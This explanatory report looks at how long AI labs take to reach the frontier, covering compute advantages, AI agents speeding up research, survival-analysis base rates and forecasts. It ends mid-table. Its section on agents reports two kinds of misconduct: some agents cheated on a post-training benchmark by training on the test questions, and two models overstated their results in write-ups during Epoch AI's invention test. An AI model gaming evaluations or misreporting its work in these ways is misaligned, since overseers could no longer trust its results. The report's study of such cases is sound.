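Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Distillation is estimated to remove roughly half of that lead. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months of lead before distillation and about half that after it. These months measure how far the follower is behind, so a lab that doubles its chips may gain them by building a better model in the same time, without finishing any sooner.

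## Are AI agents shortening development?

Extra chips do little to speed up the human work of writing software, cleaning data and deciding what to try next. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could shorten this work. They have made much of the engineering faster, and at Anthropic they have probably sped up research as a whole. There is much less evidence that they can invent important training methods on their own, or that labs now finish projects sooner.

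How much time agents save depends on how much of the work they affect. If they speed up a share p of a project by a factor s and leave the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law. Suppose coding and data cleaning take three months of the hypothetical 12-month project. If agents do them eight times faster, the project takes 9.4 months, an overall speed-up of 1.28 times. Even if those tasks took no time at all, the project would still take nine months. To save more, agents would have to choose and run experiments better, or find methods that need fewer of them.

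### One researcher and 3.5 months

In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil reported that a single researcher had built a base model, Mirendil-Base, in 3.5 months. Computing, including experiments, cost less than $10 million, and agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code. Mirendil wants to automate the development of AI models, and had raised $200 million in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026).

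At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for H100s, $10 million pays for 5 million chip-hours, or about 2,000 chips running for the whole 3.5 months. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.8 million hours on a similar chip, so this budget is small for a base model but enough for a run of that size.

Mirendil-Base is more unusual for the size of its team than for its development time. Meta's copy of GPT-3 took only 78 days but needed a core team of 11, and even Hugging Face's recent estimate for a model like Llama 3 was two or three people. Mirendil-Base is therefore better evidence that agents reduce the number of people a project needs than that they shorten development. Nobody knows how long the same researcher would have taken without agents.

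The company's founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, also had a lot of experience. Hamid (2026) writes in *Mirendil* that both worked on pretraining for Google's Gemini, and that Mehta then started Anthropic's work on automated AI research. Hamid's firm has invested in the company, but these are fairly simple facts about the founders' careers.

Part of the evidence comes from Mirendil's internal code, which agents presumably wrote too. A model trained on a lot of agent-written code could predict such code well without being better at programming in general. Mirendil also tested the model on other repositories, which answers this objection better if people wrote the code in them than if agents did.

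Mirendil-Base is also a base model, not yet a frontier assistant. As Magic's results showed, a base model can predict text very well and still need a lot of post-training. The 3.5 months should therefore be compared with the time other labs need for preparation and pretraining, not with their full project times.

### Writing code

The evidence that agents save time is strongest for programming. MirrorCode tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the engineer would have taken roughly 6 to 49 times as long. But the original code is public, so the model may have seen it in training, and most work at a lab doesn't come with a finished program to check against.

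Inside a lab, the easiest thing to count is the code itself. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out what this implies for a researcher's total output. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else, and coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI:

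researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding. Other standard assumptions give estimates between 2.3 and 2.9, according to METR's (2026) published version of the analysis. The lower estimates assume that AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. All of the estimates could be too high if agents write longer programs to do the same job, or too low because they assume that AI helps only with code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

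If researchers get 2.8 times as much done, the lab speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. If the cluster is already full and every researcher has twice as many ideas, many of them will have to wait to be tested.

Direct experiments on programmers would be more convincing, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower between February and June 2025 (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). It began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but later decided the results were unreliable. Developers were avoiding tasks that they might have to do without AI. One said that working without AI was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber (METR, 2026). If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment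 will understate the benefit.

Surveys don't have this problem, but people judge their own speed poorly. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The earlier estimate is for the same spring in which METR's experiment measured a slowdown. Although the two studies covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, the contrast is still a good reason to discount self-reports. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

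OpenAI made one of the few claims about calendar time in July 2026, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's 81-page system card does not mention this.

### Running experiments with a clear target

Agents are also good at experiments whose results a computer can score. The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 attempts by 18 models, each working alone. The starting recipe needs 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600.

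| Model | Best result | Share of gap closed | Result after 24 hours | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 81.7% | 3,010 steps | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (best set-up) | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | Not given | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 963 | 6.1 |

Claude Fable 5 closed about 41 per cent of the gap on the first day and needed more than a week to double that. Part of its lead over the other models comes from this extra time, since Opus 5 was only 35 steps behind it after 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol came last even though it ran the most experiments of these four models.

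A frontier lab would value an employee who could do this without supervision, but most of its experiments are much harder to organise. An agent can try hundreds of small changes in a speedrun because each attempt is cheap and gives a clear result. But a frontier lab has to check whether each change still helps at full scale, which can be very expensive.

Post-training is closer to the work that labs do before a release. In early 2026, a benchmark gave agents a fixed amount of time to improve small base models. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent, while the labs that built those models had reached 51.1 per cent. That closes 36 per cent of the gap, compared with about 6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Newer models would probably do better. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, so a lab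 that uses agents for this work has to spend some of the time it saves on checking.

### Inventing new methods

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested invention more directly. Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that two of the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups.

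Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are better evidence of how well they can apply an idea than of whether they would have come up with it. Any test of this kind becomes outdated once the answer enters the training data.

Fable 5 did very well in the speedrun but very badly here. This is only weak evidence that agents are much better at improving a recipe step by step than at finding a new one, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

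Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agent's papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

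The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

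The sample is only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. However, repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, so a poor choice of model or software is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These failures do not mean that models lack new ideas in general. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI has helped solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A computer can check a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction is promising.

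How much agents can shorten development depends on how much of a lab's progress requires this kind of judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by some of the same researchers, argues that even speeding up the easily checked work a hundredfold would make little difference overall if the rest stays slow. They accept that work on efficiency, where results are easy to measure, is already moving quickly. Kirgis and colleagues write that they do not know how much frontier development needs open-ended research. If people can supply the few important ideas and agents can do the rest, labs could speed up a great deal before agents can come up with such ideas themselves.

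### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The best evidence about a whole lab comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

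The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

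| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped at Anthropic | Amount of code | 8 times |
| Kwa's calculation | One researcher's output | 2.3 to 2.9 times |
| Polls of Anthropic's staff | Their own sense of their productivity | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's capability index | Yearly gain on benchmarks | 1.9 times |

The last row is the most relevant to development times because it measures the models rather than the activity that went into them. The poll figure is the least useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure comes from informal votes on the messaging service Slack about the best internal model, and METR considered it very weak evidence.

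METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7 times. Anthropic's staff told METR that the benefit comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, but that is changing. According to Rodriguez, Claude carried out from start to finish almost none of the company's research work early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

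The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he puts the speed-up at about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mostly on other evidence. But Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the public report, so outsiders can't weigh it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

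Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Anthropic may partly have been catching up, in which case the frontier has accelerated less than Anthropic has. The index covers only tasks that are easy to grade, and agents help most with those.

A speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times seems most reasonable. An improvement that used to take Anthropic a year would then take between six and eight and a half months. Anthropic wrote in a share-listing document of 10 November that AI had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, and that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold.

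### Does faster research mean earlier releases?

As with extra chips, a lab can use faster research to build a better model instead of finishing sooner, and METR's figure would be the same in both cases. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. That is roughly one every six weeks, but as with release dates, the gap between models doesn't show how long each one took to build.

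Anthropic has also chosen to develop more slowly than it could. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the company to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200 and has decided on 90, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). These speeds are an analogy, not measurements. He said the rest of the gain goes into building the model in the right way.

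The clearest change to development schedules so far is a delay. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so nobody can confirm the delay. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. If the delay affects any release date, it should be that of a model that has not yet started training.

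## How can this record be turned into a base rate?

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. Four well-funded labs that started since 2021 have reached the frontier, after 18, 28, 38 and 40 months. Their average of 31 months is probably too low as a forecast for the next new lab, because it leaves out the labs that are still trying and one that lost most of its staff on the way. To get a useful base rate, a forecaster has to decide which cases are comparable without looking at how they turned out.

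### Choosing the event and the cases

Suppose the question is how long a well-funded new lab will need to reach the frontier. The time is measured from the month the lab was founded to the release of its first frontier model. The dates below come from the earlier table of labs, so Kimi K3 counts as Moonshot's first frontier model.

Eight labs fit the question reasonably well: Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Inflection, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and Reflection. SSI has published so little that including it is partly a guess. Meta and Microsoft are excluded because they already had data centres and AI programmes when they restarted, and Z.ai because it began in 2019, before there was a chatbot market to enter. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop are excluded because they are trying to build something other than a frontier language model.

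"Well-funded" is hard to apply fairly. Investors give more money to labs that do well, so choosing labs by the total they have raised so far would favour the successes. Choosing them by what they could spend near the start is better, but the start can be unclear. Reflection's founders spent their first year working on coding agents in secret, according to FutureSearch, and launched the company publicly in March 2025 with $130 million. They did not raise $2 billion and present it as an American lab for open frontier models until October 2025.

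FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* dates Reflection's founding to March 2024. The company released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, 31 months later, on 16 October 2026. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, while fifth place required 54, so Reflection is still an unfinished case. Counting from its change of plan instead of its founding gives only 12 months so far.

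### Counting the unfinished labs

Averaging only the successes creates survivorship bias because it leaves out slow and failed labs. Counting every unfinished lab as a failure would be too pessimistic, since some may still build a frontier model. SSI is a censored case because it had gone 28 months without a known frontier model when last checked, and nobody knows how much longer it will need.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers often use to estimate survival times, uses both kinds of case. At each arrival, it compares the number of labs that arrived (d) with the number still waiting just before (n). The share of labs still short of the frontier is then

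share still short = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each month in which a lab arrived. An unfinished lab counts in n for as long as anyone has followed it and then drops out.

| Months since founding | What happened | Labs still waiting just before | Share still short afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | DeepSeek arrived | 8 | 0.875 |
| 21 | Thinking Machines last checked | 7 | 0.875 |
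| 24 | Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff | 6 | 0.875 |
| 28 | xAI arrived, SSI last checked | 5 | 0.70 |
| 31 | Reflection last checked | 3 | 0.70 |
| 38 | Anthropic arrived | 2 | 0.35 |
| 40 | Moonshot arrived | 1 | 0 |

At 28 months, for example, one of the five remaining labs arrived, so the share of labs yet to arrive falls from 0.875 to 0.875 × 4/5 = 0.70. On this estimate, about 30 per cent of labs arrive within three years. The median is 38 months, when the share yet to arrive first falls below half. That is seven months longer than the average for the labs that arrived.

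The estimate drops from 0.35 to zero at 40 months because Moonshot, the only lab still being followed at that point, arrived then. The drop does not mean that every lab will arrive within 40 months, and the curve gives almost no information about what happens after about three years.

### How much one lab changes the answer

With eight labs, the estimate is very uncertain. The usual formula for its error gives a 90 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 69 per cent for the share that arrives within three years. Even that interval assumes the list of labs and all the dates are right. The table shows how the estimate changes if they are not.

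| Change to the record | Share that arrives within 36 months | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 38 months |
| Date Moonshot's arrival to Kimi K2 Thinking | 65% | 32 months |
| Start Reflection's clock in October 2025 | 36% | 38 months |
| Leave out DeepSeek | 20% | 38 months |
| Add the restarts of Meta and Microsoft | 33% | 38 months |
| Add Z.ai, which took about 84 months | 26% | 38 months |
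| Add five labs that never arrive | 17% | None |

The date for Moonshot matters most. Counting Kimi K2 Thinking would bring its arrival forward to 32 months. Only Anthropic and Moonshot have been followed for that long without arriving earlier, so this one arrival halves the share of labs still short of the frontier. Counting Kimi K2.6 instead would give an intermediate figure of 37 months. That model came fourth in April 2026, three points behind the leaders, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*.

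Mistral began in 2023 and was not among the six labs above 50 points in July 2026. Adding it as an unfinished lab would have the same effect on the three-year figure as adding Z.ai. Mistral could reasonably be on the main list, and its absence shows how easily a list built from famous successes and recent start-ups misses older labs that fell behind.

The five labs in the last row are hypothetical, but dozens of real AI start-ups get little attention. If five of them had tried to build a frontier model and would never succeed, only 41 per cent of labs would have succeeded within 40 months. So if the dates are right, the 30 per cent figure is more likely to be too high than too low, though an earlier date for Moonshot would raise it.

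### When another company absorbs a lab

The table censors Inflection at 24 months, as if observers had stopped following it then. Censoring is reasonable when a lab keeps working and has about the same chance of arriving as the others still in the sample. But Inflection's chance of arriving independently fell to almost nothing when its team left.

Statisticians call an event like this a competing risk. The forecaster tracks whether each lab is still waiting, has arrived or has been absorbed. The calculation is similar, but when another company absorbs a lab, that lab's share of the probability can no longer count towards arrival. For the same eight labs, this gives a 27 per cent chance of arriving within three years, compared with 30 per cent if no lab were ever bought. By the end of the curve, 85 per cent have arrived and 15 per cent have been absorbed.

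The difference would grow if a company bought Reflection. FutureSearch cites a Financial Times report that NVIDIA was discussing either a larger investment or a purchase. If NVIDIA had bought Reflection at 31 months, the ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve would not change, because it already drops Reflection at that point. Under the three-outcome method, the share of labs that eventually arrive would fall from 85 to 66 per cent. An investor who wants to know whether a lab will succeed on its own needs the three-outcome figure.

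A lab bought after reaching the frontier still counts as a success, as xAI does, because SpaceX bought it only after Grok 4. If Microsoft's team builds a frontier model, that will not make Inflection a success, because Microsoft's restart is timed separately.

### Are the old cases still comparable?

The method also assumes that newer labs face about the same odds as older ones. Several things have changed, some improving newer labs' odds and others reducing them.

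Leading models are now overtaken sooner. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, whereas the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic could therefore reach the frontier by matching a year-old model, but a lab that did the same today would still be behind.

A place near the top also costs more. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's final training would have cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The background to the question used for FutureSearch's (2026) frontier forecasts puts the cost of training a current frontier generation in the billions of dollars. Billion-dollar funding rounds have become common among new labs, but they buy a weaker position than they would have in 2023.

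On the other hand, later labs can use more published methods and better open software, and can distil stronger models. These advantages seem to have helped newer labs catch up in 2026. Z.ai started in 2019, Moonshot in 2023 and Meta's new team in 2025, yet all three crossed 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index within a few weeks of each other that summer. Artificial Analysis notes that one or two labs had held the frontier most of the time since late 2022.

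If labs of such different ages reach the cutoff together, the calendar date may predict when a lab will reach it better than the number of months since its founding. The fixed cutoff explains part of the clustering, because many improving labs can pass it at about the same time. But methods that spread to every lab at once would have a similar effect, which an estimate based only on each lab's age would miss.

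All three labs in the main list that started in 2023 have reached the frontier, and none of the three that started later has. This is only weak evidence that catching up has become harder, because the later labs have had less time and Mistral, which is not in the main list, also started in 2023 and has not reached the frontier.

### How FutureSearch makes its forecasts

FutureSearch's forecasts for individual labs imply much longer waits. It counts a lab as having a frontier model once one of its models ranks in the top five of the Artificial Analysis index, even briefly. A lab that releases nothing can also qualify through credible reporting and an independent expert assessment.

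AI agents produce the forecasts by researching each question on the web, according to *Forecast*, FutureSearch's documentation for its service. They return a range of dates, with "never" as a possible answer. The event has a 10 per cent chance of happening by the 10th percentile date and a 50 per cent chance of happening by the median date. The system then adjusts each answer to fit what it has learned about shared causes across thousands of other forecasts.

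| Lab | 10th percentile | Median | Months from founding to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | November 2027 | April 2031 | 82 |
| Thinking Machines | July 2028 | January 2032 | 83 |
| Reflection | June 2028 | October 2031 | 91 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | August 2029 | October 2036 | 131 |
| Discovery Loop | June 2029 | January 2038 | 137 |
| AMI Labs | September 2030 | June 2039 | About 163 |

These six forecasts are not independent. According to the explanations FutureSearch published in October, its system moved Thinking Machines' dates significantly later and Discovery Loop's several years later after considering the obstacles that all challengers face. If the system overestimates those obstacles, all six dates will probably be too late.

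FutureSearch has a strong record on shorter-term questions. It tests its agents by "pastcasting", in which they forecast past events using only web pages from before the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 such questions. The current version of the test has 2,386, and FutureSearch reports an average squared error of 0.112 on those with yes-or-no answers, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. Its agent also came second of 284 in a live tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026.

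However, the questions in the current test resolve within months, and FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* compares results only at 30 and 60 days, so success on the test is limited evidence of accuracy about dates in the 2030s. The long-range forecasts also change. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives June 2035 as the median date for the lab to reach the frontier, 16 months earlier than the date in the table, although the lab had published no results by mid-November 2026.

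In August, FutureSearch's median release date for Reflection's first flagship model was 25 January 2027, with an 80 per cent interval from mid-October 2026 to October 2027. Reflection released that model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026, at the start of the interval. This is the only direct check so far on the system's release dates for a new lab's models, and a single early release does not show that the system is biased towards late dates.

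### Does the record support such long waits?

All four successes in the main list arrived within 40 months of founding. FutureSearch gives SSI and Thinking Machines each only a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 41 months, and Reflection the same chance within 51. Its median forecasts for the three are about twice as long as Moonshot took and close to the seven years Z.ai took.

The Kaplan-Meier curve can't test these medians because it ends at 40 months. A simple alternative is to assume that every waiting lab has the same chance of arriving in any given month. The eight labs waited 228 months between them, and four arrived:

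monthly rate = 4 / 228 ≈ 0.0175

chance of arriving within t months = 1 − e^(−0.0175 × t)

This rate gives Reflection about a 30 per cent chance of arriving in the 20 months from October 2026 to June 2028, if nobody buys it first, compared with FutureSearch's 10 per cent. The median date would be early 2030, earlier than FutureSearch's median of October 2031. But a rate based on four arrivals is very uncertain. Its 90 per cent interval puts the chance by June 2028 between 11 and 55 per cent, and the median between spring 2028 and 2036. FutureSearch's median is well within the range of medians, but its 10 per cent chance by June 2028 is just below the range for that date.

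Reflection will probably be slower than average. Beam was 24 points short of fifth place. FutureSearch later estimated that Reflection would need a score about 2.6 times as high to match the best open-weight model, and gave it an 8 per cent chance of leading open-weight models before 2028.

Still, other labs have started far behind. The four that succeeded reached the frontier 12 to 33 months after their first major models. At the same pace, Reflection would get there between October 2027 and July 2029. This range is biased towards fast labs because it includes only successes. Even so, FutureSearch's 25th percentile is September 2029, which implies about a 75% chance that Reflection will take longer than any of the four did or never reach the frontier.

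Reflection's finances also make a long wait at its current rate of spending less likely. It pays SpaceX about $150 million a month to rent computing power and has raised about $4.6 billion. That would cover at most 31 months of rent, even if the company had spent nothing before the rental began in June 2026. To remain independent until its median date of October 2031, it would need to raise more money or spend much less. It can end the lease on 90 days' notice, which would make its money last longer but leave it with less compute to catch up. An earlier success or a sale seems more plausible than five more years of spending at the present rate.

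The record weakly supports somewhat earlier dates than FutureSearch gives for all three labs trying to build general models. A forecaster could reasonably raise the probability for mid-2028 from 10 per cent to perhaps 15 or 20. Raising it to 30 would ignore how far behind Thinking Machines and Reflection are, and how many failed labs are missing from the list.

### Is there a three-year minimum?

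In its forecast for Discovery Loop, FutureSearch (2026) argues that a lab not yet aiming at the general frontier would need at least about three years, even if it changed course immediately and raised billions. It bases this on xAI's 28 months, Moonshot's roughly three years, and SSI's first two years without a release.

Some of these waits were shorter under FutureSearch's own top-five rule. DeepSeek is missing from FutureSearch's list of precedents, but *AI race heats up* (Ngo, 2025) reported that it had the third-best model in March 2025. That was at most 20 months after DeepSeek was founded. The *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) put xAI's latest model in the leading group before Grok 4 came out, which probably shortens xAI's wait to about 25 months. Moonshot qualifies at 32 months with Kimi K2 Thinking.

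These labs were aiming at general models from the start, so they are imperfect precedents for a lab that changes course. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is the closest precedent. It needed at most 21 months, though it began with a large cluster. Discovery Loop has advantages too. Its founders include Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who helped build Google's AI systems and its Gemini models, and Google's parent company has invested in it.

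Three years is therefore a reasonable typical figure for a lab that starts trying to build a frontier model, but the record does not support it as a minimum. FutureSearch does not treat it as a minimum in its own forecast either. Discovery Loop was announced in August 2026, and FutureSearch's 10th percentile for it is June 2029, two months short of three years.

Ineffable's median of October 2036 mostly reflects doubt about whether it will ever build a model that the index can measure. Its founder, David Silver, has said that language and code are "in good hands" elsewhere. Suppose Ineffable had a 55 per cent chance of trying to build a general frontier model from its founding and, if it tried, succeeded at the average rate of the eight labs. Its overall chance of success would not pass 50 per cent until about 137 months after founding, in early 2037. The 55 per cent is invented, but the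 example shows how uncertainty about a lab's aims can push the median a decade away, even if such a model usually takes three or four years to build.

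## What do these durations imply for forecasts of AI capability?

The time labs have taken in the past is good evidence of which models will appear in the next few months, and reasonable evidence of how soon rivals will match them. It is very weak evidence of when AI will first do something no model can do today.

### Models already in training

A lab that will release a new base model within a few months has probably already started training it. The Indian Express reported, for example, that Anthropic's latest known unreleased model, codenamed Model 4, finished training in September or October 2026.

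Grok 4.5 came out about six weeks after its base model was ready, and GPT-4.5 about five months after its final run. If Model 4 takes no longer than GPT-4.5 did, Anthropic will release it by the end of March 2027. This forecast is hard to check because Model 4 is a codename, and Anthropic may decide not to release the model. METR found an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company has never released.

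Project time is a better guide to a model's release date than to its ability, because post-training can still change the model a lot. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that Anthropic kept improving Claude Mythos Preview for two months before announcing its successor. Developers can also find problems late, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned release.

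The same reasoning gives a rough release date for the model from Anthropic's next pretraining run, which the company has moved to January 2027. If the run takes 90 to 165 days, like GPT-4.5's, and the release follows six weeks to five months later, the model will arrive between mid-May and mid-December 2027. Anthropic can still release better models before then by doing more post-training on a base model it already has.

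### Abilities that rivals will copy

Once one lab has released a model, the lag helps predict when others will match it. Claude Fable 5 became public on 9 June 2026, so a forecaster who assumed a six-month lag would have expected an open-weight model to match it in early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it around early November on the index that Sebastian Raschka uses. This is only one case, and the six-month figure comes from a different index.

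Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so a lag of four to eight months gives a date between March and July 2027. The new American chip rule could push this date later.

A forecast also has to specify which ability it covers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development leaderboard in July 2026, but the State of AI Report points out that this was a lead on one task, not in general. A forecast of when a Chinese model would lead at building websites needed to assume a much shorter lag than a forecast about overall capability.

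### Abilities that no model has yet

Followers know that the goal can be reached, but pioneers may not, so how long followers take is a poor guide to how long pioneers need.

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd himself had given only a 7 per cent chance of this by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

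Knowing that DeepSeek took 18 months to reach the frontier, or Moonshot 40, would not have improved either forecast. Other kinds of evidence might have helped a little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that trends in compute, investment and the effect of scale on models have real predictive value. They help forecast how fast models improve overall, but the forecaster still has to judge how capable a model must be to solve a famous open problem. The researchers in the survey probably set that level much too high.

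### If training runs stop getting longer

Longer runs have been one source of the growth in training compute, so a limit on run length would slow that growth. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year over the same period. Compute is the product of run length and computing speed, so without longer runs the growth would be

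5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold a year

The 3.6-fold growth comes from more chips, faster chips and better utilisation. If runs stop lengthening at the limit of about nine months and nothing else changes, frontier compute will grow at this slower rate. Combining the extremes of the two intervals gives a range of 2.7-fold to 4.6-fold.

| | Runs keep getting longer | Run length stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 5-fold | 3.6-fold |
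| Time for a tenfold increase | 17 months | 22 months |
| Increase after three years | 125-fold | 46-fold |

Epoch AI also writes that longer runs have supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018. The calculation above gives a smaller share. Because the growth rates multiply, the share has to come from their logarithms:

ln 1.4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.21

This is about a fifth. The two shares cover different periods, and run length probably grew faster between 2018 and 2020 than it has since. If total compute also grew fivefold a year in those two years, and the data end in 2025, runs would have had to lengthen about 2.8-fold a year in those two years to account for a third of compute growth over the whole period. That is plausible if the earliest runs were very short. The fifth is the better guide to what a lab would lose now because it excludes those early years.

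If training runs stop getting longer, capability growth should slow less than compute growth, because training methods are improving too. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, compute and methods together currently give a 15-fold yearly gain. With fixed run length, the gain would be about 11-fold, which is 12 per cent slower on a logarithmic scale. With tenfold algorithmic progress, the slowdown would be 9 per cent. Benchmark progress might therefore slow by about a tenth if it follows this combined gain, but it may not, since much of the recent progress came from post-training.

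Epoch AI suggests that developers could also make up the difference by building training clusters faster or spreading a run across several clusters. The computing speed available to each run would have to grow fivefold a year, instead of 3.6-fold, to keep compute growing fivefold. A large new data centre takes one to two years to build, so a lab that wants the extra chips in 2028 has to plan for them by 2027.

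Better utilisation would help. Raising it from the 20 per cent that Microsoft AI achieved with MAI-Base-1 to DeepSeek's 39 per cent would add as much compute as two years of lengthening runs. A lab could also give the final run more of its chips. OpenAI used about a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs in 2024, so it could double that share and still have four fifths left for other work. But neither change can continue for long, and giving the final run more chips leaves less compute for experiments.

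### Does a new training idea take two years to use well?

In 2025 a commentator used the time Anthropic and Google took to catch up with OpenAI's chatbots to estimate how long labs need to make good use of a new training idea. The commentator expected labs to take about two years to get good at reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, the main technique behind reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so two years would end in late 2026, and the commentator gave a range of 2026 to 2027.

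One way to test this is to look at how long a task models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task by how long a human expert needs for it, and then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these results:

| Model | Release | Length of software task |
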